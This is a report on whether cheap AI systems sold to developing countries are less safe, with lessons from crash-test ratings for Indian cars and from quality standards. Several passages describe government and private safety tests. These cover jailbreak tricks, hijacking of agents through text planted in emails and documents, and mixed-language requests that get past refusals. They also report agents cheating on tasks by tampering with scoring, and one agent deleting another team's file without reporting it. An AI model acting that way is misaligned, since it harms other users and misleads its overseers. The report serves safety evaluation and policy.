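# Minimum safety standards for AI in price-sensitive developing countries: lessons from cheap cars and generic medicines

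## What is a safety floor, and why do cheap markets rarely produce one?

A safety floor is the minimum level of safety a product must meet before anyone may sell it or use it for a given purpose. Rich countries have safety floors for cars, medicines and many other products, along with the laboratories and inspectors to enforce them. Many low- and middle-income countries (those below the World Bank's high-income line) have similar rules on paper but few means of checking compliance. Their buyers also have less money, so they choose more on price.

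AI now raises the same problem. A clinic or farm-advice service on a small budget will tend to pick the AI system it can afford, and its government may employ nobody who can tell whether that system is safe. Cheap cars and generic medicines (copies of drugs whose patents have run out) reached the same buyers decades earlier. Governments, charities and UN agencies tried several ways of holding those products to a minimum standard, and researchers have measured the results. It is still unclear how much of that experience applies to AI.

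### The four parts of a floor

A working safety floor has a written standard, a test, a certificate, and a penalty for selling without the certificate. The standard sets out what the product must do, and the test shows whether it does. A body other than the maker issues the certificate, so that people who could not run the test themselves can know the result. Without the penalty, a maker who expects to fail skips the test.

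| | Car | Medicine | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Occupants survive a set crash | Right ingredient, right dose, no contaminant | Refuses dangerous help, does not mislead a patient, works in the user's language |
| Test | Crash a sample car with dummies inside | Analyse samples, inspect the factory | Put large sets of questions to it, try it with real users |
| Certificate | Approval of the model for sale | Marketing authorisation | Statement from an outside evaluator |
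| Penalty | Refusal to register the car, recall, fine | Seizure, loss of licence | Exclusion from public contracts, fine, blocking |

Some well-known schemes include only some of these parts. New car assessment programmes publish crash-test ratings but cannot stop a car from being sold. The World Health Organization's prequalification programme assesses medicines for buyers and regulators but leaves punishment to national authorities.

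The AI column is the least settled, and its language requirement is easy to underrate. AI systems still do worse in languages that are rare in their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. They can also be less safe in those languages. *LSR* (2026), a test of refusals in West African languages, points out that developers evaluate the safety of leading models almost entirely in English. A high refusal rate in English may therefore not hold for the same request in another language. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers African languages more broadly, notes that a garbled answer can look like a refusal, so a model that is merely bad at a language may be scored as safe in it.

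### What the product is, in the case of AI

With a car or a pill it is obvious what the inspector should test. With AI it takes a few definitions.

A model is the part of an AI system that has learned from data. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. The system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with components such as an interface, filters and web access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system around it.

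Models reach their users in two ways. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can monitor how people use the model, change it or cut off a customer. An open-weight model has weights that anybody can download, modify and run. Someone who trains such a model further, for example on Swahili medical texts, produces a derivative model. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model in a product or service, such as a hospital with a symptom checker or a bank with a chatbot. The developer and deployer are often different organisations in different countries.

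Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Developers layer them so that one failure does not let everything through. Attackers can still get past them. In its November 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

Open-weight models are harder to test because whoever runs one can remove its filters or train it further to strip out its refusals. A worst-case assessment therefore has to consider how the model behaves after deliberate tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how to estimate this rigorously as an unsolved problem. It also puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, which makes them too capable for a regulator to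 ignore.

### Why the market does not supply a floor by itself

A buyer in a showroom can see a car's paint and price but not whether its body shell will hold in a crash, and she will not find out later unless she crashes. A patient who recovers does not know whether the tablet cured him. AI users face the same problem because a wrong answer about a dose can read as smoothly as a right one.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), named after American slang for a bad car, is the classic account of what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a safe product costs 70 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 30 and is worth 40. Buyers who could tell them apart would mostly buy the safe one, because it is worth 30 more than it costs to make, while the unsafe one is worth only 10 more.

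Now suppose buyers cannot tell which products are safe. They will pay at most the average value of the products on sale. If eight in ten are safe, that average is 88, and makers of both safe and unsafe products can sell. If five in ten are safe, it is 70, and makers of safe products only break even. If four in ten are safe, it is 64, so makers of safe products lose money on each sale and leave the market. Only unsafe products then remain, and the price can be no higher than 40.

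Even a market that starts out healthy can deteriorate. At a price of 88, a safe maker earns 18 per sale and an unsafe one 58, so any maker free to choose has a reason to make the unsafe product, and each one that does lowers the average quality on the market. The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own version, where cars vary continuously in quality and buyers value any given car at one and a half times what its owner does. At any price *p*, only owners who value their car at *p* or less will sell, so the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to an owner and three quarters of *p* to a buyer. Since that is less than the price, nobody buys at any price, even though both sides would gain from trading every car.

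Akerlof had poor countries in mind, where he thought quality varied more than in rich ones. He described Indian housewives checking rice from the local bazaar for stones that sellers had deliberately added, matched to the grains in colour and shape. Around the same time, some form of quality control covered about 85% of India's exports. Akerlof's cost of dishonesty included both what cheated buyers lose and the honest trade that never takes place.

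Markets do have defences, including the guarantees, brand names, chains and licences that Akerlof lists. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) examines another, in which a good maker pays for a certificate instead of leaving the market. The best sellers certify first, which lowers the average quality among the others and gives the next best a reason to follow. But certification requires someone to run a test that buyers believe.

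Low prices weaken reputation as a defence against unsafe products. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, drawing on 1981 work by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, explains that the threat of losing repeat customers disciplines a seller only if those customers are profitable. With the same numbers, suppose a buyer will make five purchases in all unless the first one disappoints. At a price of 80, an honest maker earns 10 on each of the five sales, which only matches the 50 a cheat earns on one, so honesty needs a price at least 10 above cost. Few poor households buy many cars, however, and if the buyer purchases only twice, the price would have to be 110. That is more than the safe product is worth, so reputation cannot work.

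Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, found that high-quality goods have to sell above cost, or sellers will cut quality before buyers notice. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, showed that price competition can eliminate this premium. A good reputation is worth less as price competition intensifies. The reputation argument also assumes that buyers recognize a bad product after using it, but they often don't notice when a product is unsafe.

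Buyers' tastes and low incomes both favor low-quality sellers. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) models two competing firms. In the model, the low-quality firm comes to dominate, first in market share and then in profit, as the basic benefit of having the product grows relative to what people will pay for quality. A family choosing between a flimsy car and no car is in roughly this situation.

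*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for AI. In the study, 330 people each made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each decision, they could rely on themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were "lemons" that were right 15% of the time, while the rest were right 90% of the time. With no information about the systems, participants picked lemons about as often as they would have by chance, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. They overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine.

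Other groups saw an accuracy label that went to every good system and a third of the lemons. The label led to about 1.2 more correct decisions in ten when there were few lemons and 0.8 more when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of this decline occurred because a labelled system was good seven times in eight in the first market, two times in three in the second and one time in four in the third. A test that passes some lemons therefore helps least when lemons are most common. The participants were online volunteers facing fixed prices, and the hidden quality was accuracy, not safety. Safety is if anything harder to observe than accuracy was in this study, where participants learned after every decision whether it had been right.

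Even a perfect label would not protect people other than the buyer. Unsafe cars kill pedestrians, weak antibiotics breed resistant infections, and an AI model that helps with a cyberattack harms people who never used it. Suppose the unsafe product above also does 25 worth of damage to strangers. A fully informed buyer who cannot afford 70 still gains 10 by buying it at 30, but society loses 15 overall. Better information would not prevent this loss, so the case for a floor is stronger for safety than for comfort or finish.

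### When a minimum standard helps buyers, and when it hurts them

In the example, banning the unsafe product brings the safe makers back, and each sale then creates 30 instead of 10. But the ban also leaves a buyer with only 50 to spend with nothing. Economists have argued for almost half a century about which effect is larger.

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, showed that the decline in quality Akerlof described occurs generally in markets where only sellers know quality. He also showed that a minimum standard raises welfare in some cases, though it is usually not the ideal remedy. In his model, as described by the blog Healthcare Economist, a little regulation always helps because the worst sellers lower the price that other sellers can get. Beyond some point, the loss in supply from a stricter standard outweighs the gain in quality. The standard helps most when buyers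 care a lot about quality, when they will buy nearly as much at a higher price, and when extra quality is cheap to provide. Leland also warned that an industry left to write its own standard will probably set it too high, which keeps competitors out.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger agreed about the lemons problem but disputed the claim that licensing always helps. Licensing may not help if better sellers have lower costs, so a lemons market alone is not enough to justify a standard.

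*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, firms pay for quality up front, as when they design a stronger body shell, and then compete on price. A standard forces the cheap maker to improve. The better maker already met the standard, but it improves too in order to stay distinct. The quality gap between them still narrows, so they compete harder and prices fall relative to quality. Every buyer ends up better off, and more people buy.

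Whether a minimum standard raises welfare depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, kept the up-front costs but had firms compete over how much to produce, and found that even a mild standard lowered total welfare. Pezzino, an economist at the University of Manchester, modeled three such firms and also found a loss for the country when all of them are domestic, but the country may gain when foreign firms can enter. A country that imports most of its cars and AI cannot determine from theory alone which case applies to it.

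The first of two more serious objections is that a standard only takes options away if buyers can see quality before they buy. *The welfare implications of minimum quality standards* (Bockstael, 1984) found that net benefits fall in that case. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen argue, as Stanford GSB (2018) reported, that prices already drop to reflect the charlatans in a market, so driving them out mainly reduces competition and raises prices. But lower prices protect buyers only if they have a fair idea of how many bad products there are, and the participants in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues did not. Lower prices also don't protect pedestrians from unsafe cars.

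The other objection is about enforcement. Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, concluded that a minimum standard is never part of the best feasible policy when quality is costly, even if buyers cannot see it. They use oranges as their example and assume that no third party, not even a court or government, can verify quality either. Their proof fails without that assumption. So the disagreement is largely about the second part of a floor, a test that an outsider can run at a bearable cost.

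### What makes a comparison between industries fair

Cars, medicines and AI differ so much that a loose comparison could support almost any conclusion. A fair comparison matches equivalent parts of each safety floor, such as a crash test with a model evaluation, rather than a crash test with a law. It measures deaths, failed medicine samples or harmful answers, not the number of regulations passed. It also accounts for what would have happened without a standard, because products can improve as old designs go out of production.

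The product on sale may also differ from the one that passed the safety test. Crash-testing one car gives good evidence about others of the same design, provided the maker builds them all alike. Medicines vary from batch to batch, and heat can spoil a good one on its way to the pharmacy. The provider of a hosted AI model can change it overnight, and anyone can change an open-weight model.

Border control and buying power also matter. Cars and medicines usually cross a border where an official can stop them, but AI models arrive over the internet. A health ministry or aid agency ordering for millions of patients can insist on a certificate, while a household buying one car cannot. A scheme that worked because of border checks or a large buyer is therefore weak evidence for what would work in a market that has neither.

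## Are the AI systems that win on price less safe?

In tests that governments and private evaluators published in 2026, the cheaper models mostly refused fewer dangerous requests than the best American ones. Price explains only part of this difference, because some makers' models behave far better than others' at any given price. A model that behaves well in English may also behave badly in Bengali or Swahili. Nobody appears to have measured how many people in poorer countries are harmed as a result.

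### How far price decides

JibuDocs is a legal technology company in Nairobi that turns paper records into searchable databases. It was founded in 2021, according to Stanford CodeX's *JibuDocs* entry. Its founder, Sentai Simons, adapted a Chinese open-weight model using about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Simons estimated that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and called the saving "the difference between having a business and not having a business". His estimate has no published breakdown, but even if it is ten times too high, the commercial service would still have cost at least four times as much.

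The other case reporters often cite is Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google research scientist, leads the work at Sunbird AI. According to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), the developers tried tools from Meta and Google before choosing Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Xinhua reports that they chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to adapt with local data. The developers' paper, *Sunflower*, describes two models derived from Qwen 3, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

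Many buyers pay for a hosted model by the token, which is a word or part of a word, instead of downloading a model. In June 2026 the American magazine Foreign Policy compared prices per million output tokens. The article's Chinese translation (彼得斯, 2026) lists about $3.40 for the Chinese model Kimi, $25 for Claude Opus 4.7 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At those prices, a small organisation running an advice line that answers 10,000 questions a day with 500 tokens each would use 150 million output tokens a month and pay about $510 for Kimi, $3,750 for Claude or $4,500 for GPT-5.5. The comparison somewhat overstates Kimi's price advantage, because Anthropic and OpenAI also sell smaller models for less.

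Some companies divide work between Chinese and Western models. One is Curacel, a Nigerian firm that processes insurance claims and uses models from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). Its account resembles Simons's on a smaller scale. The company said the Chinese models did about as well for less money on high-volume jobs such as data extraction and customer support, Xinhua reported.

Download figures show the same pattern. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, reported in August 2026 that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads over six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that developers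 had published more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen models and 83,000 of Google's. Alibaba's Qwen team puts the number of Qwen derivatives at more than 300,000.

These download counts are a poor measure of how many people use each model. One automated system may download the same file a thousand times, and a clinic that pays for ChatGPT isn't counted. The counts are also worldwide totals, so they include downloads by developers in Silicon Valley, who Munga notes are turning to Chinese models too. A regulator in Kampala or Dhaka would want to know which models local hospitals, banks and schools run, but download counts don't show this.

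Much of the evidence on price has also passed through state media with an interest in it. *美媒：当非洲人遇上中国AI大模型* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, translates a New York Times article of 5 August 2026. Human Progress' *China's AI Is Surging Across Africa* quotes the English original, which describes Mwebaze as one of thousands of African developers who turned to Chinese models within a year. The quoted passage also mentions Kenyan entrepreneurs who use the models for legal services, so the JibuDocs story probably comes from that article too. *Пекин победил в гонке ИИ. Вот чем китайские модели превосходят американские* (2026), on the Russian state-owned site InoSMI, translates a September article in Foreign Policy that also gives low cost as a reason for the models' popularity. The Western originals make the main claim believable, but the half a dozen outlets that retell the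 stories of Simons and Mwebaze provide only two cases between them.

For newer work, Munga reports, Mwebaze used Gemma, Google's open-weight models. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train as Qwen 3 and need less computing power to run. They also fit on a phone and can be trained to handle speech, which matters where many people cannot read. Sunbird AI's published model list now includes versions of Sunflower built on both Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. China Media Project also calls the original use of Qwen a practical choice. Developers like these pick whatever suits the job at a price they can afford, so a minimum safety standard aimed at Chinese models would miss the next cheap model from somewhere else.

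None of these accounts lists safety among the reasons for choosing a model, as one would expect if buyers cannot tell how safe a model is.

### What government testers found

The most detailed public test of a cheap model is the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the assessment calls it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

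CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers with no extra filters, as a company hosting its own copy might do. It tested the American models through their makers' paid services, with the usual filters. These tests fairly reflect what each kind of customer gets, but they do not show how the models would compare if both had filters or neither did. CAISI also cautions that results could differ for someone who buys GLM-5.2 as a hosted service.

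GLM-5.2 answered questions about sensitive biology more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and was moderately resistant when testers added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks in which CAISI had it work step by step on code that exploits a software flaw.

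The assessment also tested a risk that matters more to an ordinary business. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as answering email, can come across text that an attacker has planted to make it do something else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on each model, placing the attacker's text in emails, calendar entries and documents. None took control of GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software that kept searching for better attacks, GLM-5.2 lasted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

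GLM-5.2 was weaker than its American rivals on biology, inconsistent on cyberattacks and fairly strong against hijacking. A single score would have hidden these differences. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models also matters for minimum safety standards, since it suggests that a maker of low-priced open-weight models can improve their safeguards and stay in business. CAISI does not report how much Z.ai spent on GLM-5.2's safeguards.

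CAISI calls its measurements a lower bound on misuse because it did not test models with their refusals removed. The measured results are the relevant ones for a buyer like JibuDocs, which has no reason to remove refusals, but not for someone planning an attack, who does.

Britain's AI Security Institute joined CAISI later in July to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The main test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

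That result shows only that Kimi K3's own safeguards failed to stop it. It doesn't compare them with the American models' safeguards, because the testers had switched off those models' outer filters to see the most the models could do. The simulated network also had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

The two assessments together show why a cheap model can have weak safeguards and still do limited damage. How much a model helps an attacker depends on its capabilities as well as which requests it complies with, and both models were less capable than the best American ones. That protection does not last, since CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before. A regulator who accepts weak safeguards in a cheap model because it is not very capable would have to reassess that decision within months.

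### Is price the cause?

GLM-5.2 differs from the American models in CAISI's test in more than price. It is Chinese and open-weight and ran without external filters, while the American models are closed and had their filters on. Any of these differences could account for the results. Comparing models from a single maker would isolate price better, because they share much of their training and safety work.

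Gray Swan, a security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it makes some such comparisons possible. One of its 17 tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching the goal by breaking a limit the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

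Whether an agent cheats, for example by faking its results, is separate from whether it refuses dangerous requests, such as helping with a weapon. An agent can be safe in one respect and not the other. For a small company that gives an agent access to its accounts, cheating may well be the more common problem.

OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8% of runs, and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, cheated in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its sibling Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The worst result on the test was 62.8%, from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google has used the Flash name for its faster and cheaper models, but this one is also from an older generation, which may explain part of the gap. Gray Swan's overview doesn't list prices, so any link to price is inferred from each model's place in its maker's range.

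If that inference is right, a maker's cheaper model can be much worse than its more expensive one or hardly worse, depending on the maker. The choice of maker mattered more than the choice of model within OpenAI's range, since Gemini 4 Neon cheated about seven times as often as GPT-6.2 Sol. The ordering was the same in Gray Swan's separate misuse tests, which measure the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, that chance was 2.9% for Astra, 3.3% for Sol and 6.2% for Neon.

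Openness and nationality don't reliably indicate safety either. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most. But two closed American models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs, did worse than any of them.

Gray Swan also pays volunteers to attack models without telling them which one they are facing. In its November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia (11.4% of attempts), and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%). If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making ten attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time against Nemotron and 3% of the time against Terra.

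A government can learn something about a model's safety from its price, but far too little to replace testing. The safest models in these tests were expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a buyer who simply paid more, or who avoided Chinese models, could still end up with one of the worst agents tested.

### Safeguards in African and South Asian languages

CAISI's assessment does not break its results down by language, although the West African tests described earlier suggested that English results may not carry over to other languages. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) compile further measurements in *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide*, mainly from their own group's earlier experiments.

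For one of those experiments, researchers translated harmful and borderline requests into ten languages, producing 3,150 prompts, and gave them to open-weight models including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The languages ranged from English and Chinese, which have plenty of training data, to Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which have little. The models gave far more unsafe answers in the languages with little data. Extra safety training in English often failed to fix this. Translating the text before filtering it often failed too, because translation introduced errors.

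People in India, Kenya or Egypt also often mix languages within a sentence. In another experiment, attempts to get harmful help succeeded about 9% of the time in English and about 69% when the same requests mixed languages. The rate passed 90% in some Arabic and Hindi cases. The same weakness appeared in text written by ordinary users. A correction for this problem recovered about 80% of the lost safety without retraining the whole model.

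Wrong information is also harder to correct. When researchers edited facts inside models in English and then asked about them in seven other languages, the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. If a provider corrected a dangerous dose for a children's medicine in English, a nurse who asked in Kannada could still get the old dose, even if the provider's checks in English showed the right one.

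Standard filters miss some harms. Banerjee and colleagues describe a test across 11 cultures, on subjects such as religion, migration and corruption. Small and medium-sized models passed the usual checks for abusive language, yet local reviewers judged many of their answers insensitive or harmful. Training the models on local people's judgements reduced the problem and often improved the answers overall.

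These findings come largely from one research group and from open-weight models that developers have since replaced. The tests of harmful requests covered only open-weight models, so they cannot show whether expensive closed models have a smaller language gap, which is the most important comparison here. If closed models do have a smaller gap, poor buyers are worse off both because their model is weaker and because its safety drops more in their language. Otherwise, a Bengali speaker who pays for the best model may be getting much less safety than its English results suggest.

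### Does training on a local language weaken safeguards?

Sunflower's developers made it by training a general model further on Ugandan languages. This is probably the most useful thing a small developer can do with an open-weight model, but it may also damage the model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that further training on harmless material made models comply with more harmful requests. Models learn to refuse through training, and further training on examples that never call for a refusal can weaken that behavior.

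But further training can also strengthen safeguards if it includes safety. In the ten-language experiment, researchers found the small parts of each model most responsible for harmful answers in a given language and adjusted only those. Changing about 3% of the parameters made the models safer in all ten languages and left their general ability intact. A small organisation that could not afford to retrain a model might be able to afford this, but it would first have to know that its model was unsafe.

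A derivative can also become more dangerous while refusing the same requests, because a general model's weakness in a language can accidentally limit the harmful help it gives. As an invented example, suppose a general model receives 100 harmful requests in Luganda, a major Ugandan language. It refuses 40, garbles its answers to 40 because its Luganda is poor, and gives real help with 20. A derivative with good Luganda refuses the same 40 but garbles only 10, so it helps with 50, two and a half times as many.

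A tester could measure this by putting the same requests, in the same languages, to Qwen 3 and Sunflower and having Ugandan speakers judge the answers. No such comparison seems to be public. China Media Project did question Sunflower in a local language, but its questions were about China and Ugandan politics, so they tested for political slant rather than dangerous help. The comparison matters in practice because the Ugandan government has had a partnership with Sunbird AI since 2023. Sunflower may be safe for farm advice, but a certificate for Qwen or Gemma would not establish that.

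### Harm to users and harm to others

Most of the tests above ask whether a model would help someone attack other people. Few of JibuDocs's customers are likely to ask it about biological weapons. A law firm is at greater risk from a tool that invents a court judgment, leaks a client's file or follows instructions hidden in the other side's documents. Sunflower's farmers need correct advice on pesticides. For users like these, GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking matters more than its record on biology, and accuracy in the local language probably matters more than either.

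A cheap open-weight model can even be the safer choice for a user. A firm that runs one on its own computers does not have to send confidential records to a company abroad, and nobody can withdraw the model or change it overnight. But the firm becomes responsible for work that a hosted provider would otherwise do, such as filtering and monitoring for abuse. Self-hosting costs less partly because it does not include these services, and a small firm might not provide them itself.

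The comparison with cars is weaker for harm to others. A car with bad brakes endangers people on the roads where its owner drives, so a country that keeps such cars out protects its own pedestrians. But someone planning a cyberattack can download an open-weight model from anywhere, and the target may be on another continent. If Kenya required every hospital and bank to use well-protected models, their patients and customers might be safer, but attackers would have the same tools as before. They could still use the least protected capable model available anywhere, and its maker cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

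Fraud in local languages is an important exception. A fraudster who wants to cheat people in Luganda needs a model that writes good Luganda, and the best one may be a local derivative. The victims are also likely to be local. A national standard could help with crimes like this, at least where the model runs as a hosted service whose operator can cut off abusers.

A single pass mark for "AI safety" would therefore serve poor countries badly. It might pass a model that refuses every question about chemistry but is useless or dangerous in a clinic, and fail a modest model that gives reliable advice on maize, for reasons unrelated to farming. A minimum standard tied to a system's purpose could require a medical system to be accurate in its patients' languages, and require evidence about weapons and cyberattack risks for a general model that anyone can download. The price pressure that JibuDocs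 faced falls mainly on the first kind of system, which the published tests cover least.

### What nobody has measured

None of the published tests ranks models by what buyers in low- and middle-income countries pay and then compares their safety. Such a study would need the price of the whole system, including computers, staff and filters, because the price per token leaves out most of that for anyone who hosts a model. It would also need to test the systems people use, because a result for an underlying model may no longer apply to derivatives such as JibuDocs and Sunflower.

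It is also unclear how many people use each system. A model that has a poor safety record but serves only a few hundred programmers may matter less than a slightly flawed one that answers a million questions about pregnancy.

The largest gap in the evidence is that there appears to be no count of people whom cheap AI systems have injured in Uganda, Kenya, India or any comparable country. Researchers can count car deaths by make and model because a crash leaves a wreck, usually a police report and often a hospital record, but bad advice from a chatbot leaves almost no trace. A farmer who sprays the wrong chemical may blame the weather or the seller, and a doctor who treats the poisoning has no reason to ask which AI model was involved. The number of injuries could be small or large, and a low refusal rate in a laboratory is not enough to determine which.

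Researchers would also need to measure the harm these systems prevent, as well as the injuries they cause, because many of these users have no better source of advice. Before Sunflower, a farmer who spoke only a minor Ugandan language may have had no forecast. A system that is wrong one time in twenty could still prevent more losses than it causes. Researchers could test this by tracking crop losses and pesticide poisonings among farmers who receive its advice and similar farmers who do not.

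## How did cheap cars become safer?

India's cheap cars became safer under pressure from crash ratings, which began in 2014, and a crash-test law, which took effect in 2017. The first five models tested independently all scored zero stars out of five. Less than five years later, the Tata Nexon became the first Indian car to score five. Nobody appears to have measured how many lives these improvements saved, and the ratings and the law overlapped so much that their effects are hard to separate.

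### A pass mark and a public ranking

A vehicle regulation sets a pass mark, and a government that adopts it can keep cars that fail off the market. The usual regulation for frontal crashes is UN Regulation 94. Testers crash a car at 56 km/h into a barrier with a crushable face that overlaps only 40% of the car's width. This imitates a collision with an oncoming car that has strayed over the centre line. The test is hard because less than half of the car's front must absorb the impact.

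*Council Decision of 18 July 2005* (Council of the European Union, 2005) reproduces the regulation's limits as they stood then. The dummy's head may not accelerate at more than 80 g for more than 3 milliseconds in total, and its chest may not compress by more than 50 mm. Similar limits apply to the neck, thighs, knees and shins. No door may open during the crash, but afterwards at least one door per row must open without tools. A car fails if it does not meet every one of these requirements. Countries in the underlying UN agreement recognise each other's approvals, so they do not have to repeat the test.

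A new car assessment programme, or NCAP, tests cars at a higher speed and publishes ratings that have no legal force. Its frontal test is usually at 64 km/h, which involves about 31% more energy than a test at 56 km/h. Global NCAP, a British charity, supports these programmes around the world and has tested cars itself in countries without one. According to Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India's Cars Are Unsafe*, the charity's backers at the time of the first Indian tests included the FIA Foundation and the World Bank's road safety facility.

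Global NCAP's *Assessment Protocol Adult Occupant Protection* (2025) explains how crash test results are turned into a star rating. Sensors in the dummies record forces and movements, which testers convert into points on a sliding scale. A chest compression of 22 mm or less earns the full four points and one of 42 mm earns none, so 32 mm earns two. Testers then deduct points for dangers that the readings may understate. For example, the chest score loses two points if the seat belt pulled on the dummy's shoulder with more than 6 kilonewtons, which would leave the car with 32 mm of compression with no points for the chest.

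A chest score of zero after such a deduction limits the whole car to one star. If chest compression exceeds 42 mm, the car gets no stars. A compression of 45 mm satisfied the UN rule in 2005 but would give a car zero stars under the 2025 protocol. The same star limits apply to the head and neck, so a maker cannot offset a lethal steering wheel with good knee protection.

A car can earn up to 16 points in the frontal crash and 16 in a side crash. Five stars require 27 of these 32 points, four stars 22, three stars 16, two stars 10 and one star 4. Any rating above one star also requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Three stars or more also require pedestrian protection and head protection for occupants in a side crash.

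### India from 2014 to 2026

Global NCAP crash-tested its first five Indian models at a German laboratory in October 2013 and published the results in Delhi on 31 January 2014, according to its *SaferCarsForIndia Timeline*. The cars were the Maruti Suzuki Alto 800 (India's best-selling car), Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo, which together accounted for about a fifth of new car sales. Global NCAP had chosen the entry-level version of each. None had airbags, and all five scored zero. Only the Figo passed the lower-speed UN test, because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel.

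In crash tests, the bodies of the Alto, Nano and i10 gave way so badly that airbags would not have prevented serious injuries. The Figo and Polo held their shape, and their main flaw was the lack of airbags. Volkswagen withdrew the version of the Polo without airbags as the results came out, and the version with two airbags scored four stars.

Other companies were hostile to the tests. In March 2014 Andy Palmer, a Nissan vice-president, called them "absurd". That November, Global NCAP gave zero stars to the Maruti Suzuki Swift and to Nissan's new Datsun Go, and asked Nissan to withdraw the Go. The Indian carmakers' association accused Global NCAP of "scaremongering". Maruti Suzuki's chairman argued that adding safety features would make the roads less safe, presumably because families who could not afford the more expensive cars would stay on motorcycles. *Global NCAP tests show how cars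 sold in India fall short* (2014), from the American insurers' crash-testing institute IIHS, notes that both cars were legal to sell because India did not yet require cars to meet the UN standard.

Nissan gave way within five months, confirming in March 2015 that the Go would get better steel and front airbags. Toyota had already promised airbags in every model it sold in India. In August 2015, a court in the state of Assam temporarily stopped sales of cars that had failed the tests.

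Renault took longer. In May 2016 its small Kwid scored zero in three consecutive tests. David Ward, who was then running Global NCAP, recalled in *Democratising safety* (2018) that the early version's body shell collapsed, which made an airbag pointless. Renault worked with the charity on further tests, strengthened the shell and offered a driver's airbag as an option. By 2018 the Kwid with these upgrades met the UN frontal standard.

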